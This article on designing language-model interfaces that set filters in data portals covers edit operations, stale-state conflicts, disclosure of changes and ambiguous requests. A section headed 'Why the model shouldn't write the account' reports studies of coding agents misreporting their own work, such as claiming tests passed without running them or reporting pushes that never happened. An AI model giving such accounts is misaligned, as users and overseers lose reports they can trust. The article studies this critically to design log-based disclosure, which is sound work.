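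An operation should also contain the final value where possible, instead of a change relative to the current one. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), part of Chrome's WebMCP documentation, describes a pizza design page that registers a tool to add, remove or toggle the sauce or the cheese. The tool calls a function in the page's own code, which a button could also call. Suppose there is no cheese, and both the user and the model are about to add some. If the user adds it first, a "toggle" from the model takes it off again, while an "add" leaves it on. For the same reason, "set the minimum age to 60" is safer than "lower the minimum age by 5".

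### What constraints can't catch

Format rules and validation can stop a large class of errors before they reach the user. Here are some ways in which the model could get the donor request wrong:

| The model's error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Gives the minimum age as "elderly" | The format, which requires a number |
| Filters on `donor_years`, which doesn't exist | The list of fields |
| Sets the minimum age to 650 | The range of ages in the data |
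| Sets the minimum age to 56 instead of 65 | Nothing |
| Filters on `age_at_diagnosis`, which is a real field | Nothing |
| Leaves out the liver filter | Nothing |

The last three errors are silent, like the one in the cartokit study that produced a map of total votes instead of the Democratic lead. Cartokit's constraints allow only columns that exist, but they didn't prevent this error because both columns existed.

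Missing operations are particularly hard to detect automatically, because every operation the model emitted may be correct. One of the experts who tried YAC asked for "slideseq datasets by organ", meaning datasets produced with a particular laboratory technique. YAC drew a chart of datasets by organ but didn't filter for the technique. The expert knew the field well enough to doubt that so many organs had slideseq data, but someone newer to it could easily have believed the chart.

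A second model could compare the request with the operations and might catch some of these errors, but it could also misread the request. So the user still needs to check the result. Structured operations make this easier, since the user can compare "age at diagnosis: 65 and over" with what they meant without reading any code.

### Requests outside the vocabulary

Users will ask for things that a fixed set of operations can't express. YAC shows only records that pass every filter, so it can't handle "donors who are over 65 *or* have liver samples". In the running example, 80 donors are 65 or over, 50 have liver samples and 18 are in both groups, so the correct answer is 80 + 50 − 18 = 112 donors. If the model approximated this by setting both filters, the user would see only 18 donors.

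Constrained output can make this problem worse. If the model can emit only valid edits, and none of them does what the user asked, it has to emit a wrong one. The edit language therefore needs to include a way for the model to refuse. Cartokit has a reserved diff called "unknown" for requests that the model can't translate, and YAC has Rebuff. Lange and colleagues report that an earlier version of YAC without text replies was more jarring when users reached its limits. People in their study appreciated being told that a request wasn't possible.

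To refuse a request well, the model needs a description of what the rest of the application can do. Five of the 12 experts asked YAC for data or for help with downloading it. YAC has a download button, but the model had no information about it and gave general instructions for the wider data portal instead. Three experts, including one of those five, asked to start over or return to an earlier state, which they could also do only through the controls. The developer should describe every button to the model, including those it can't press.

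If users keep asking for something the vocabulary doesn't support, the developer can add an operation to it, such as one that combines filters using "or". Lange and colleagues can make a change to YAC in minutes now that it uses tools. An earlier version used a model they had trained specially to write chart specifications, and each adjustment took days or weeks of retraining.

For rarer requests, the model could use a less restricted tool. YAC has templates for common charts and a general tool that lets the model write any chart in the system's specification format. A portal could go further and let the model write code that reads the data but can't change the state. The code would find the 112 donors, and the portal would record the result as an ordinary `set_values` operation listing their identifiers. The user could then see the filter and remove it like any other. But the filter wouldn't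 have an age slider or include donors added to the table later, so the interface should label it as a fixed list.

### Telling the model about manual changes

If the user drags the age limit from 65 to 62 and then types "now lower it by two years", the model needs the new value in its input, because the last limit in the conversation was 65. The protocols that connect models to interfaces handle this in different ways.

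AG-UI includes the whole current state in the input to each run of the agent, according to its *State* document, part of an unratified draft of version 1.0. Moving the slider changes the application's copy immediately, and the agent receives 62 when the user sends the next message. A2UI can similarly send the application's current data along with the user's actions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Its MCP Apps extension lets a tool return working controls inside a chat. By default, both the model and these controls can call a tool, so a slider and the model can send the same operation (Model Context Protocol, *MCP Apps Overview*, 2026). Developers can also hide a tool from the model, which is useful for controls such as refresh buttons.

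In MCP Apps, the controls send the model a context update when the user makes a manual change. The Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiUpdateModelContextRequest* specifies that each update overwrites the previous one, and that the chat program will typically hold the latest update until the user's next message. AAIF's *Anthropic’s Lessons from Building MCP Apps*, an account of a talk by two Anthropic engineers, describes a PDF viewer that sends an update whenever the user turns a page. This approach saves money because someone can flip through 100 pages without using any tokens, and the model still receives the current page number when they ask a question.

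But overwriting can also lose information. Suppose the user lowers the age limit to 62 and then removes the liver filter. If the portal sends a short note about each change, the second note overwrites the first, so the model receives only "user removed the liver filter" and continues to use the old limit of 65. The launch announcement for MCP Apps has sample code that sends "User selected option B", which works for a single choice but would lose the earlier change here. The portal should send the full list of filters and the state version every time.

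### Rejecting proposals based on an old state

Even with good updates, the state can change while the model is working. Suppose the portal is at version 8, with a minimum age of 65, and the user types "lower the age limit by five years". The model reads 65 and proposes 60. Before the proposal arrives, the user drags the slider to 62, which creates version 9 and gives 21 donors. Applying the proposal would now overwrite the user's choice. Because the proposal is marked as based on version 8, the portal can detect that it is out of date and reject it.

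It would be better for the portal to leave the limit at 62 and show a button that offers 60 than to ask the model to try again. The model would read the new limit of 62 and propose 57, which the user probably doesn't want, because they typed the request when the limit was 65.

A version number for the whole state will sometimes cause needless rejections. If the user only changed a chart's colour in the meantime, the proposal to lower the age limit is still fine. The portal can avoid this by checking just the values that the model relied on. AG-UI sends changes as *JSON Patch*, a standard format for lists of small edits such as add, remove and replace. It also includes `test`, which changes nothing and succeeds only if a value is what the sender expected:

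```
test      /filters/age/min   65
replace   /filters/age/min   60
```

Under AG-UI's draft *Snapshots and Deltas*, the application rejects the whole patch if the test fails, keeps its previous value and issues a warning. The designer still has to make that warning visible, because the code in AG-UI's current documentation writes it to the browser's developer console, where few users would look.

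The tests have to cover everything that the proposal depended on. Suppose a user types "lower the age limit until there are at least 20 donors", then switches the organ filter from liver to kidney while the model is working out that the limit should be 62. The minimum age is still 65, so a test of that value alone passes. But 62 was the right answer only for liver, so the patch needs to test the organ filter too. If a developer can't tell which values the model used, checking the version number is safer.

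Another option is to prevent simultaneous edits. An example in assistant-ui's *AG-UI Protocol*, a guide to building a chat interface on AG-UI, disables a button while the agent is running. That's reasonable if the model takes two or three seconds, but if an agent works for ten minutes, the user loses the controls when they may want to correct something.

Developers can't rely on the protocol to settle these conflicts. AG-UI's current documentation advises them to write their own strategies for conflicting updates. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) points out that MCP's July 2026 revision also doesn't determine whether an application should reject an outdated change.

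Wang also tested how much these protections help by varying only the interface while keeping the task, the model and the introduced failure the same. Interfaces with protections such as version checks and safe retries reduced unsafe changes by 50.0 percentage points across three families of models. Since Wang caused the failures on purpose, the result doesn't show how often such problems occur in normal use. It does suggest that a capable model can't make up for a missing check, because it can't detect that the state has changed.

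Sometimes an operation succeeds but the reply gets lost. The model receives only a timeout, which doesn't show whether the operation needs to be retried. Setting an age limit to 60 twice does no harm, but if an item is added to a shopping cart twice, the user may buy two. To prevent this, the software can give each operation a unique identifier, which the model reuses when it retries, and ignore any operation it has already applied. In Wang's experiments, interfaces with this kind of protection reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points.

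## Showing what changed and how far it reaches

Structured operations give the portal everything it needs to describe a change, but the designer still has to decide what to show and where. *Disclosure* means showing the user that the model changed the state, what it changed and where the change applies. The donor example has only two filters to disclose, but the interface can still easily mislead the user.

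### What a disclosure has to state

After "show me old donors with liver samples", the portal could state the following. We assume that the samples table has 600 rows.

| What to state | For this request |
|---|---|
| The change | Two new filters |
| Exact values | Age 65 and over; organ: liver |
| Scope | Every chart and table, until someone removes the filters |
| Effect on counts | 18 of 200 donors, 27 of 600 samples |
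| Author | The model, which read "old" as 65 and over |

The values have to be exact. If two of the 18 donors are 65, then "65 and over" includes them and "over 65" doesn't.

*Scope* is the set of views, tables or records that a change affects. It's harder to state than the values because a filter on one table can also affect others. The liver filter shortens the list of donors and also hides the remaining donors' non-liver samples. Suppose the 18 remaining donors gave 63 samples, 27 of them from the liver. A user who sees "18 donors, 27 samples" could easily conclude that these donors gave only 27 samples.

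A filter may also apply to less of the data than the user expects. Lange and colleagues note that YAC carries filters only between directly linked tables. Suppose the donor portal worked the same way and had a third table of data files, each linked to a sample but not directly to a donor. The liver filter would apply to the files, but the age filter would apply only to the donors and samples. A chart of files would then include files for liver samples from donors of every age, while the chart next to it showed only donors aged 65 and over. The chart of files would need a note that the age filter doesn't apply to it.

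An interface should show which records a count is based on. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026), a study of what models write about charts, includes a scatterplot of penguins' flipper length against body mass. Versions of GPT and Gemini both reported 342 penguins. The source table has 344, but two have missing measurements and don't appear in the plot, so 342 was correct only for the chart. The donor portal could have the same problem. If three of the 50 donors with liver samples have no recorded age, any age limit the user sets will exclude them. "18 of 200 donors" is correct, but the portal should add that three donors with liver samples have no recorded age.

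Who set a filter matters because users have more reason to check a number the model chose than one they set themselves. The donor portal can use the same control for both kinds of filter, as YAC does, and add a label such as "set by the assistant from 'old'". If the user then drags the slider to 62, the label should change to "set by you" and drop the word "old", since the model didn't derive 62 from that word.

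### Where to show it

There are four obvious places for this information, and each leaves something out.

| Place | Good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Explaining a change right after the request | Later changes |
| Filter bar | Showing which filters are active now | What just changed |
| Affected chart or table | Showing the scope where the user is looking | Effects on views that are off the screen |
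| History list | Showing the order of changes, their authors and the old values | Which of the listed changes still apply |

A chat message goes out of date quickly. If the user moves the slider to 62, the message still gives a cutoff of 65 and a count of 18. After a few more requests, the message scrolls out of sight, but the liver filter still affects every chart.

A filter bar solves this by staying on the screen. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard for more than 4,300 public submissions on a planned EU consumer law. Its sidebar has seven filters, such as country and company size, which users set by hand. The filters combine and apply to all five tabs and every count at once. The sidebar can also show which model extracted the topics from the submissions, with what settings and when. The dashboard reads these details from the extraction software's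 output files. Even here, the counts have different bases. A line at the top gives 4,324 submissions, while the box labelled "Submissions" shows 4,187 because it counts only those with extracted topics.

A filter bar looks almost the same after the model replaces 65 with 60, so the portal could briefly highlight the filter and show "65 → 60".

Showing the change in the affected view can expose errors that a summary hides. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool for checking agents that browse the web. It opens live versions of the pages the agent relied on, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place and highlighted. In one example, an agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit searched in Highland Park instead. The user can see and correct the wrong location on the page. An ordinary link might open the site without the filters, so the user would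 have to rebuild the search to find the mistake. In a test with 14 people, the tool saved time and raised confidence but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

In the donor portal, a caption under each chart would serve much the same purpose, for example "18 of 200 donors: age 65 and over, liver samples".

A history list is worth having in the portal, but it should show operations and leave out calls that changed nothing, such as counting rows. Zhang and colleagues examined agents' work on 96 web tasks and found that a user needed only about three of the 12 steps in an average task to verify the answer. The rest were steps like loading homepages and running searches that the agent abandoned.

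### Inferred filters as editable search facets

Search products can put the filter bar directly under the search field. *A Unified Structured Query Understanding Framework for Industrial Semantic Search* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn's job search does this. A small language model turns a query such as "easy apply remote data entry clerk" into constraints of fixed types, such as company or location. The page immediately shows each inferred constraint as a *facet*, a filter button that the user can edit.

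This is particularly useful when the model adds something the user didn't type. Liu and colleagues list hallucinated filters among the failures they try to prevent. The system also fills in details from the user's profile, so "near my location" may become "near Bay Area, CA". If the location appears as a facet, a user with an outdated profile can see the problem and fix it without rewording the query.

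Facets can still mislead if they all look alike. In LinkedIn's search, a location can exclude jobs from the results, while a job title helps the system find and rank relevant ones. If both appear as the same kind of button, a user might assume that the search has excluded every job without that title. The interface should mark which facets exclude results.

In a two-week experiment, LinkedIn's new system reduced failed requests by 17.13% and increased successful applications and saved jobs by 0.49%. It replaced a set of older components, so these results don't show how much the facets contributed.

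### What 12 experts made of YAC's filters

YAC already had many of these displays when Lange and colleagues tested it. A filter bar listed the active filters, a status bar showed how many records remained in each table, and each filter also appeared in the chat as a control that the user could adjust.

The researchers interviewed 12 experts, including postdocs, professors, software developers and interface designers, who all either worked with biological datasets or had helped build biomedical data portals. The experts explored what YAC could do, charted donors' demographics and causes of death, and set and changed filters. These tasks were meant to draw out comments, so the researchers didn't measure completion rates. The researchers asked questions such as "What do you expect to get as a result?" and "Is that what you expected to happen?", then let the experts try whatever they liked.

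Two researchers reviewed the recordings and transcripts and identified 13 recurring patterns. These are the ones most relevant to disclosure:

| Pattern | Experts, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Found the text replies too long and hard to scan | 10 |
| Expected a filter to belong to one chart | 8 |
| Were confused by filters that applied to every chart | 7 |
| Understood filters that applied to every chart | 6 |
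| Asked for new, separate charts | 6 |
| Distrusted the output | 4 |

Six of the seven confused experts had expected a filter to belong to one chart, which probably caused much of the confusion. For example, one expert had a bar chart of causes of death and asked for the causes of death of donors aged 25 to 50. YAC filtered the existing chart, but the expert had expected "another bar chart, similar to the first one, with a reduced count". Lange and colleagues suggest that people bring this expectation from ordinary chatbots, where each request produces a new, separate result.

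Listing the filters in the filter bar evidently didn't make it clear that they applied to every chart, so users can misunderstand a filter even when it's visible. The scope needs its own label, such as "applies to all charts", and a caption on each chart would repeat it where people are looking. Lange and colleagues didn't test the label or the captions, so we don't know how much they would help.

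The confusion didn't always last. Four of the seven confused experts were also among the six who understood the filters. The expert who had expected a second bar chart came to prefer shared filters, because they could see many charts on one screen and filter them together. But the interviewers sometimes asked things like "why do you think no data is showing?", which probably led people to notice the filter bar. Someone using YAC alone wouldn't get that hint. The sample is also small, and we can't use it to estimate what share of users would be confused.

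The complaints about long replies are a problem for any disclosure in a chat message. Lange and colleagues had already instructed the model to be concise, but the replies were still too long. Some of the extra length came from ordinary code, which listed as many as 230 field names for a single table. For routine changes, a designer can keep the message short with a fixed template such as "2 filters added. 18 of 200 donors match."

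### Empty results and missing filters

One expert filtered out female donors, then added another filter and ended up with no data. The expert was puzzled that there were "still zero females". They tried removing a filter, found it barely helped, and said they would have liked suggestions for getting more donors.

Software can provide such suggestions without a language model. Suppose a user of the donor portal limits the list to men, forgets about it, and later asks for donors aged 65 and over with uterus samples. No donors match. The portal can run the query again without each filter in turn:

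| Filter | Donors if the user removes it |
|---|---|
| Sex: male | 6 |
| Age: 65 and over | 0 |
| Organ: uterus | 41 |

The portal should then offer to remove the "male" filter. The last option returns more donors, but it drops something the user just asked for. If no single removal helps, the portal can try removing two filters at once. These numbers are also useful when the list isn't empty. In the original example, removing the age filter would leave 50 donors and removing the liver filter would leave 80.

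It's harder to disclose a filter that the model never applied. When YAC ignored the word "slideseq" in the earlier example, it had no slideseq filter to display, and the expert noticed only because the numbers looked "factually incorrect". Showing the user's words next to the active filters would make such a gap easier to spot. If the donor portal dropped the liver condition, the user would see:

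```
You asked for:    old donors with liver samples
Active filters:   age 65 and over
Showing:          80 of 200 donors
```

Errors like this also affected how people judged correct results. One participant mistook sparse data for a filtering error. Another wanted "touch points on truth", or ways to confirm that the output was real. Good disclosure can therefore help people accept correct results as well as reject wrong ones.

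### Why the model shouldn't write the account

The easiest way to show users what changed is to have the model describe what it did in a *self-report*. The software can instead build the description from the *action log*, its record of operations and tool calls, and from the resulting state.

The largest comparison of the two comes from coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, with 355,942 tool calls. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its self-report and used two measures of completeness:

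- *Omission* is the share of the agent's actions that no claim in the report refers to. The mean was 0.906, so the reports covered about one action in eleven.
- *Recoverability* is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading or editing a file. The researchers scored each list with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match with the log and 0 for no match. The mean was 0.202.

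These figures sound worse than they are, because both measures mostly reflect how much shorter the reports are than the logs. Each claim could match only one action, and the median session had 59 actions and four claims. Even if all four claims were true and matched different actions, omission would be 1 − 4/59 = 0.93 and F1 would be 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the observed median of 0.14.

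Using only the agent's last message also makes omission look more common than it is. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied many of the same sessions. They found that sessions with Claude Code, the agent in most of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, had a median of five user messages. If the agent reported some of its work after the user's second message, that work could still count as omitted because the agent's last message didn't mention it.

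The more worrying result is about plans. Agents often state a plan and then do something else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, and then calculated:

```
divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan
repair     = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report
```

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads, edits, reads again and edits again, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A positive repair score means the report resembles the plan more than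 the log.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair score was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Accounting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed this correlation. Users would therefore get the least reliable account of the steps when the agent had changed course, which is when they most need an accurate one. The measure covers only the order and type of actions, so it doesn't show that the reported outcomes were false.

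### The measurement that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims had no support in the log. Simple rules classified about 45% of the claims, and a language model classified most of the rest. The researchers checked 99 of the model's classifications by hand. They found support for 36% of these claims, while the model had classified 67% as supported. Cohen's kappa was only 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so they drew no conclusions from the model's classifications. The step that extracted plans from the agents' messages did pass its check, with an F1 of 0.814 against a threshold of 0.75.

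This suggests that if designers use a second model to check the first one's summary, it may be too lenient. The judge here was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

Some of the claims checked by hand were still clearly false. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but not run them. Another reported pushing changes to a remote server, but the log had no such command. Tang and colleagues found similar cases by looking for places where developers objected to what an agent had done. Of 16,118 such episodes, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, and that share grew over time even as these objections became less frequent overall. Their method can't detect false reports that developers didn't notice.

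### How far this applies to filtering

The omission figures don't apply to a request that sets two filters, because one sentence can describe both. A report is also unlikely to describe an abandoned plan when the whole task takes one step.

Claiming an outcome without taking the action behind it is more likely to also happen with filters, because it requires only one missing action. A model could leave out the liver filter and still write "Here are the older donors with liver samples", since that closely follows the request. Neither study shows how often this happens with filters, and it may be rare. But software can list two filters exactly with almost no effort, so there's little reason to rely on the model's description.

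A long session is closer to the coding case. If a user has made 40 changes to a dashboard and asks the model to summarise them, the model has to choose what to leave out. It should write the summary from the log and link to the full list.

### Numbers that the software computes

The model can still write the reply as long as it doesn't supply the numbers. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, argues that a model may influence which question a system answers but never which value it returns, because a wrong figure looks just like a right one.

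Wu describes a system that answered sales questions for retail staff for about two years. A language model helped turn a vague request into a specific question. Ordinary code matched the question to one of a few thousand templates, and the system restated it for the user to confirm. The code built the query and ran it on the database only after the user confirmed. In one of Wu's invented examples, a user types "phone sales in Riverton" and gets "Riverton had 5,100 phone sales on 2024-01-27". The user gave no date, so the date in the answer shows which day the system used.

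The drawback is that the system has to refuse any question that doesn't fit a template. It can also be wrong, because a badly written template produces a wrong figure without warning, and a user may confirm a question without reading it properly. Wu doesn't publish accuracy figures, so it's unclear how often either happened.

YAC's placeholders apply a similar idea to counts in text replies. The interface displays the computed values differently from the surrounding text, and a tooltip explains how the software produced each one. Only one participant noticed the tooltip, and they had expected it to explain the data itself.

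*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a way to check numbers after the model has written them. The software marks a number as verified only if it matches a structured record of the value, and leaves other numbers unmarked or flags them. This lets the model write more freely, but users must know what a missing mark means. For a donor count, a placeholder is simpler because the model never writes the number.

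A placeholder should specify its base, since "the number of donors" could be 18 or 200:

```
{count(donors, filtered)} of {count(donors, all)} donors match.
```

Designers also have to decide what happens to old messages. If the user lowers the age limit to 62, the number of matching donors rises from 18 to 21. Updating the earlier reply would keep it accurate, but the conversation might stop making sense. If the user had replied "only 18?", that question would now follow a message with the number 21. It's better to leave the old number and add a note such as "before you changed the age limit to 62".

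### Linking claims to checks

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and flagging claims that no action verified. For example, the claim "All tests pass" would link to the test run, or carry a warning if no tests were run.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that does something similar. It records an agent's messages, tool calls and outputs in a graph. A "supports" link connects evidence to a claim, and a "checked_by" link connects a result to the step that tested it. In one demonstration, an agent cleaned a table of air-quality readings and reported the typical daily pattern. A reviewer could trace the final claim back through the plot and summary tables to the script that produced them. The graph also showed that the script had failed on its first run and how the agent had repaired it.

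The captured records are reliable, but a language model groups and links them. Kim and colleagues warn that these links can be incomplete or wrong, so the tool keeps the original records visible.

In the donor portal, ordinary code can create the links. If the reply includes "all 18 donors are 65 or over", the software can find the youngest donor in the list and attach the result. That check would catch a filter that failed to run, but not one with a cutoff of 70 instead of 65, because everyone on that list would also be over 65. The user still needs to see the filter's exact value.

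### Reading the state back

The log alone isn't enough either, because an operation doesn't always have the effect that its arguments suggest. Take the earlier example of typing "make that 60" in a portal that, like YAC, only adds filters. The account the user gets depends on where it comes from:

| Source | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| The model's text | "Done. Now showing donors aged 60 and over." |
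| The tool call | Filter added: age 60 and over |
| The resulting state | Age 65 and over *and* age 60 and over. Still 18 donors. |

The tool call accurately records what the model requested, but only the state shows that the request did not change the list. The portal still needs the log to show who made each change and when.

To combine the two, the portal can do the following after every request:

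1. Before applying anything, save the current filters and counts. In the original example, there are no filters and 200 donors.
2. Apply the operations.
3. Read the active filters back from the state, and count the records that pass them.
4. Compare the result with the saved copy, and use the differences to update the filter bar, the chart captions and the history list.
5. Send the same result to the model before it writes its reply.

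If a request doesn't change the filters or counts, the portal should point that out. After a user says "make that 60", it could show "The list hasn't changed, because an earlier filter still requires donors to be 65 or over", with a button to remove that filter.

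## Handling requests with more than one meaning

The filter "age 65 and over" shows the user how the portal interpreted "old". This is the portal's *default reading*, the interpretation a system applies without asking. The portal could instead have asked the user for an age or shown the counts for several ages side by side. The best choice depends mostly on how often the default is right and whether users notice when it's wrong.

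### What can be ambiguous

| What is unclear | Example request | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| The field | "donors by age" | Age at donation, or age at diagnosis |
| The value | "samples from the bowel" | Small intestine, large intestine, or both |
| A vague word | "old donors" | 60, 65 or 70 and over, or the 20 oldest |
| How conditions combine | "donors with liver and kidney samples" | Donors who gave both, or donors who gave either |
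| What happens to earlier filters | "donors with kidney samples", typed after a request for old donors with liver samples | Keep the age limit, or start again |

Some ambiguities make no difference to the result. In the running example, cutoffs of 63 and 64 both give 19 donors. Filtering 200 rows takes almost no time, so the portal can run every reading of the request before it responds. If they all select the same donors, the portal doesn't need to interrupt the user to ask which one they meant.

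### How DataTone keeps track of the alternatives

In 2015, Gao, Dontcheva and colleagues, in *DataTone*, described a system that turns a typed question into a chart and remembers the other charts the question could have meant. For example, a user with a table of Olympic medallists types "show me medals for hockey and skating by country". DataTone then does the following:

1. It tags the phrases. DataTone compares every run of words in the request with the table's column names and values, and with a list of terms such as "average" and "less than". Each match gets one of eight labels, such as column, value, time or operator. A match can be inexact if its similarity in spelling or meaning scores at least 0.8, so "families earning" can match a column called "median household income".
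2. It connects the phrases. A grammar parser works out which phrases belong together, so that "more than 20000" becomes a filter on the right column.
3. It generates candidates. Each candidate, or *data specification*, is one complete choice of columns, filters, sorting and totals. DataTone runs each as a database query and drops those that return nothing or too few data points.
4. It matches the remaining candidates to chart templates. One candidate may fit several types of chart.
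5. It ranks the charts and draws the top one.
6. It adds *ambiguity widgets*, controls that show how the system read an uncertain phrase and offer the other readings. In this example, the user can choose between ice hockey and field hockey, between three kinds of skating, and between total medals and a breakdown into gold, silver and bronze.

Gao and colleagues identify six sources of ambiguity in this process. The last three concern the chart's design, so they don't apply to a portal that only filters data.

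| Source | Example | How DataTone ranks the options |
|---|---|---|
| Columns and values | "Product" could mean a product's name, category or sub-category | By similarity to the user's phrase |
| Filters, sorting and totals | "Sort" doesn't give a direction | By using the clear parts of the request to interpret the rest |
| What to measure and what to divide it by | "Sales in California and Nevada after 2012" could compare states, years or both | By usually measuring numbers and dividing them by categories |
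| Chart type | "Unemployment rate versus poverty rate" could be a scatter plot or histograms | By how well the data fits each chart, and by words such as "trend" |
| Grouping | "Sales by region by product categories" could put either one first | By the order in the request |
| Colour | The user may or may not want regions in different colours | By any explicit instruction, otherwise by avoiding too many colours |

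The clear parts of a request can help resolve the ambiguous parts. "Unemployment under 5%" must refer to the unemployment rate, because the number of unemployed people isn't a percentage. The United States has more than 30 Springfields, but if the user also asks about Neeses, a town name found only in South Carolina, DataTone ranks South Carolina's Springfield higher.

A language model would replace most of this parsing today. But a model that replies with a single tool call leaves no record of the readings it passed over, so the interface has nothing to put in an ambiguity widget. The developer can fix this by adding arguments for the user's phrase and the alternatives:

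```
set_range(table: donors, field: age, min: 65,
          phrase: "old", alternatives: [60, 70])
```

This works only if the model detects the ambiguity.

### Why readings multiply

Suppose a user of the donor portal types "chart deaths by age and weight", and each of the three nouns matches two fields:

```
deaths:   death_event   or   cause_of_death
age:      age_value     or   gestational_age_value
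weight:   donor_weight  or   sample_weight

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings
```

Choosing `cause_of_death` reduces the eight readings to four, choosing `age_value` as well leaves two, and choosing a weight leaves one. Eight charts would be tedious to compare, but three menus with two options each are easy to use, and the user only has to open a menu if its selection is wrong. The advantage grows with the number of ambiguities, since ten two-way ambiguities give 1,024 readings but only 20 menu options.

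DataTone also updates the menus together. If the user picks a chart type, the other menus drop any option that wouldn't work with it.

### Remembering corrections

A user who has chosen ice hockey once shouldn't have to choose it again in the next request. DataTone stores corrections as *soft constraints*, which raise an option's rank without ruling out the others:

```
score = default score + sum of (0.5 × recency) over past choices
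```

Recency is higher for more recent choices. Suppose `death_event` has a default score of 0.9 and `cause_of_death` has 0.8. The user has just switched to `cause_of_death`, and this choice has a recency of 1. The score for `cause_of_death` then rises to 1.3, and it becomes the default for the next request.

DataTone also counts it as weak agreement when a user leaves its interpretation unchanged. That's risky, because the user may not have noticed the interpretation. If it was wrong, the system would become more likely to repeat the error. The donor portal should learn only from choices users make explicitly, and it should label the ones it reuses, for example "cause of death, as you chose earlier".

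### What the DataTone study found

Gao and colleagues compared DataTone with IBM's Watson Analytics, a commercial product that responded to a typed question with a list of similar questions it could answer. In pilot tests, people given a task such as "plot unemployment" typed in those same words. The researchers therefore gave participants a fact, such as "North Dakota has the fewest number of people without jobs", and asked for a chart that demonstrated it.

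The 16 participants had ten minutes with each system. They correctly demonstrated an average of 5.43 facts with DataTone and 2.00 with Watson, and 14 of them preferred DataTone. On average, they used the data widgets about six times and the chart design widgets about seven times. All but one participant used widgets.

The study doesn't show how much of this was due to the widgets, because the two products differed in almost every respect and it didn't include a version of DataTone without widgets. Participants also knew what the finished chart had to show, so they could easily tell when DataTone had misinterpreted their request. Someone who doesn't know the answer has a much harder time noticing such a mistake, and the study didn't measure how often that person would accept the wrong chart.

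DataTone handled only one table at a time. If a user filtered the data by clicking on a chart, the filter applied only to the next request. Gao and colleagues considered showing filters permanently but worried that users would have to clear them by hand. This did become a problem for some people who tried YAC.

### Choosing a default for a vague word

DataTone's widgets were mostly lists, which suit a choice between a few options, such as two kinds of hockey, but not the choice of a number, such as an age. *Eviza* (Setlur, Battersby and colleagues, 2016) added widgets for quantities, dates and distances. When a user types "find large earthquakes near California", the map highlights earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above within 100 miles of the state's border. The user can change the magnitude and the distance with two sliders.

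Eight of the 12 people who tested Eviza typed at least one request that needed this kind of interpretation. At least two didn't notice the ambiguity widgets at first because they were below the chart, so these widgets should probably go next to the user's words.

A widget can also offer the wrong kind of choice. One participant who asked for "recent earthquakes" expected to choose a range of dates but got a slider for the number of earthquakes to show. The word "old" can cause the same problem, since a slider for the minimum age doesn't help someone who meant the 20 oldest donors. The portal could put a small menu beside the slider to switch between "age at least" and "oldest".

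Designers can take the starting value from outside the data or calculate it from the data. Eviza's magnitude of 5 came from a published scale. *Inferencing Underspecified Natural Language Utterances in Visual Analysis* (Setlur, Tory and Djalali, 2019) describes a system for Tableau, a charting program, that calculates the value. It treats "expensive wines" as those priced at least one standard deviation above the average. If the average donor is 61 and the standard deviation is 15 years, the same rule would set "old" at 76. A calculated cutoff adapts to each dataset, whereas a fixed cutoff of 65 would find nobody in a collection of tissue from children. But the calculated cutoff would also change as the portal added donors, so a fixed age is better for a study that other researchers need to repeat.

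The Tableau researchers asked 51 colleagues to rate the system's responses to 35 incomplete requests, and 83% of the ratings were "acceptable" or better. That figure overstates how good the defaults were, because the system produced several interpretations of each request and two of the researchers picked the best one for the survey. Some of the chosen interpretations still got low ratings. For "sort by points", the system listed each wine's paragraph-long description instead of its title.

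When a request has a vague cutoff, such as "high", an interface can also highlight the matching records instead of hiding the rest. Hearst, Tory and Setlur, in *Toward Interface Defaults for Vague Modifiers in Natural Language Interfaces*, showed 274 people a bar chart of grocery expenses and asked which view they would want in answer to a question such as "Which of my grocery expenses are high this month?" Of these people, 56% preferred to highlight several of the top bars, 24% preferred to highlight just the highest, and only 20% wanted the chart to hide the other bars.

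In the donor portal, this would mean listing all 50 donors with liver samples in order of age and highlighting the 18 who are 65 or over. The user would also see the six donors just below the cutoff. But Hearst and colleagues tested only one question about a static chart, and someone who wants to download a set of donors eventually has to exclude the others. The portal could start with highlighting and add a button labelled "keep only these 18".

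### Combining conditions

People often use "and" when a database needs "or". Evizeon, a successor to Eviza, has rules for this, which Hoque, Setlur and colleagues, in *Applying Pragmatics Principles for Interaction with Visual Analytics*, explain with data on house sales:

- If two conditions concern different fields, Evizeon joins them with "and". "Under 600k with 2 beds" has to satisfy both.
- If they are two categories in the same field, it uses "or". "Condos and townhomes" means either, because no home is both.
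- If they are limits on the same number or date, it picks the version that makes sense. "Over 400k and under 700k" needs "and", while "before 2013 and after 2014" needs "or".

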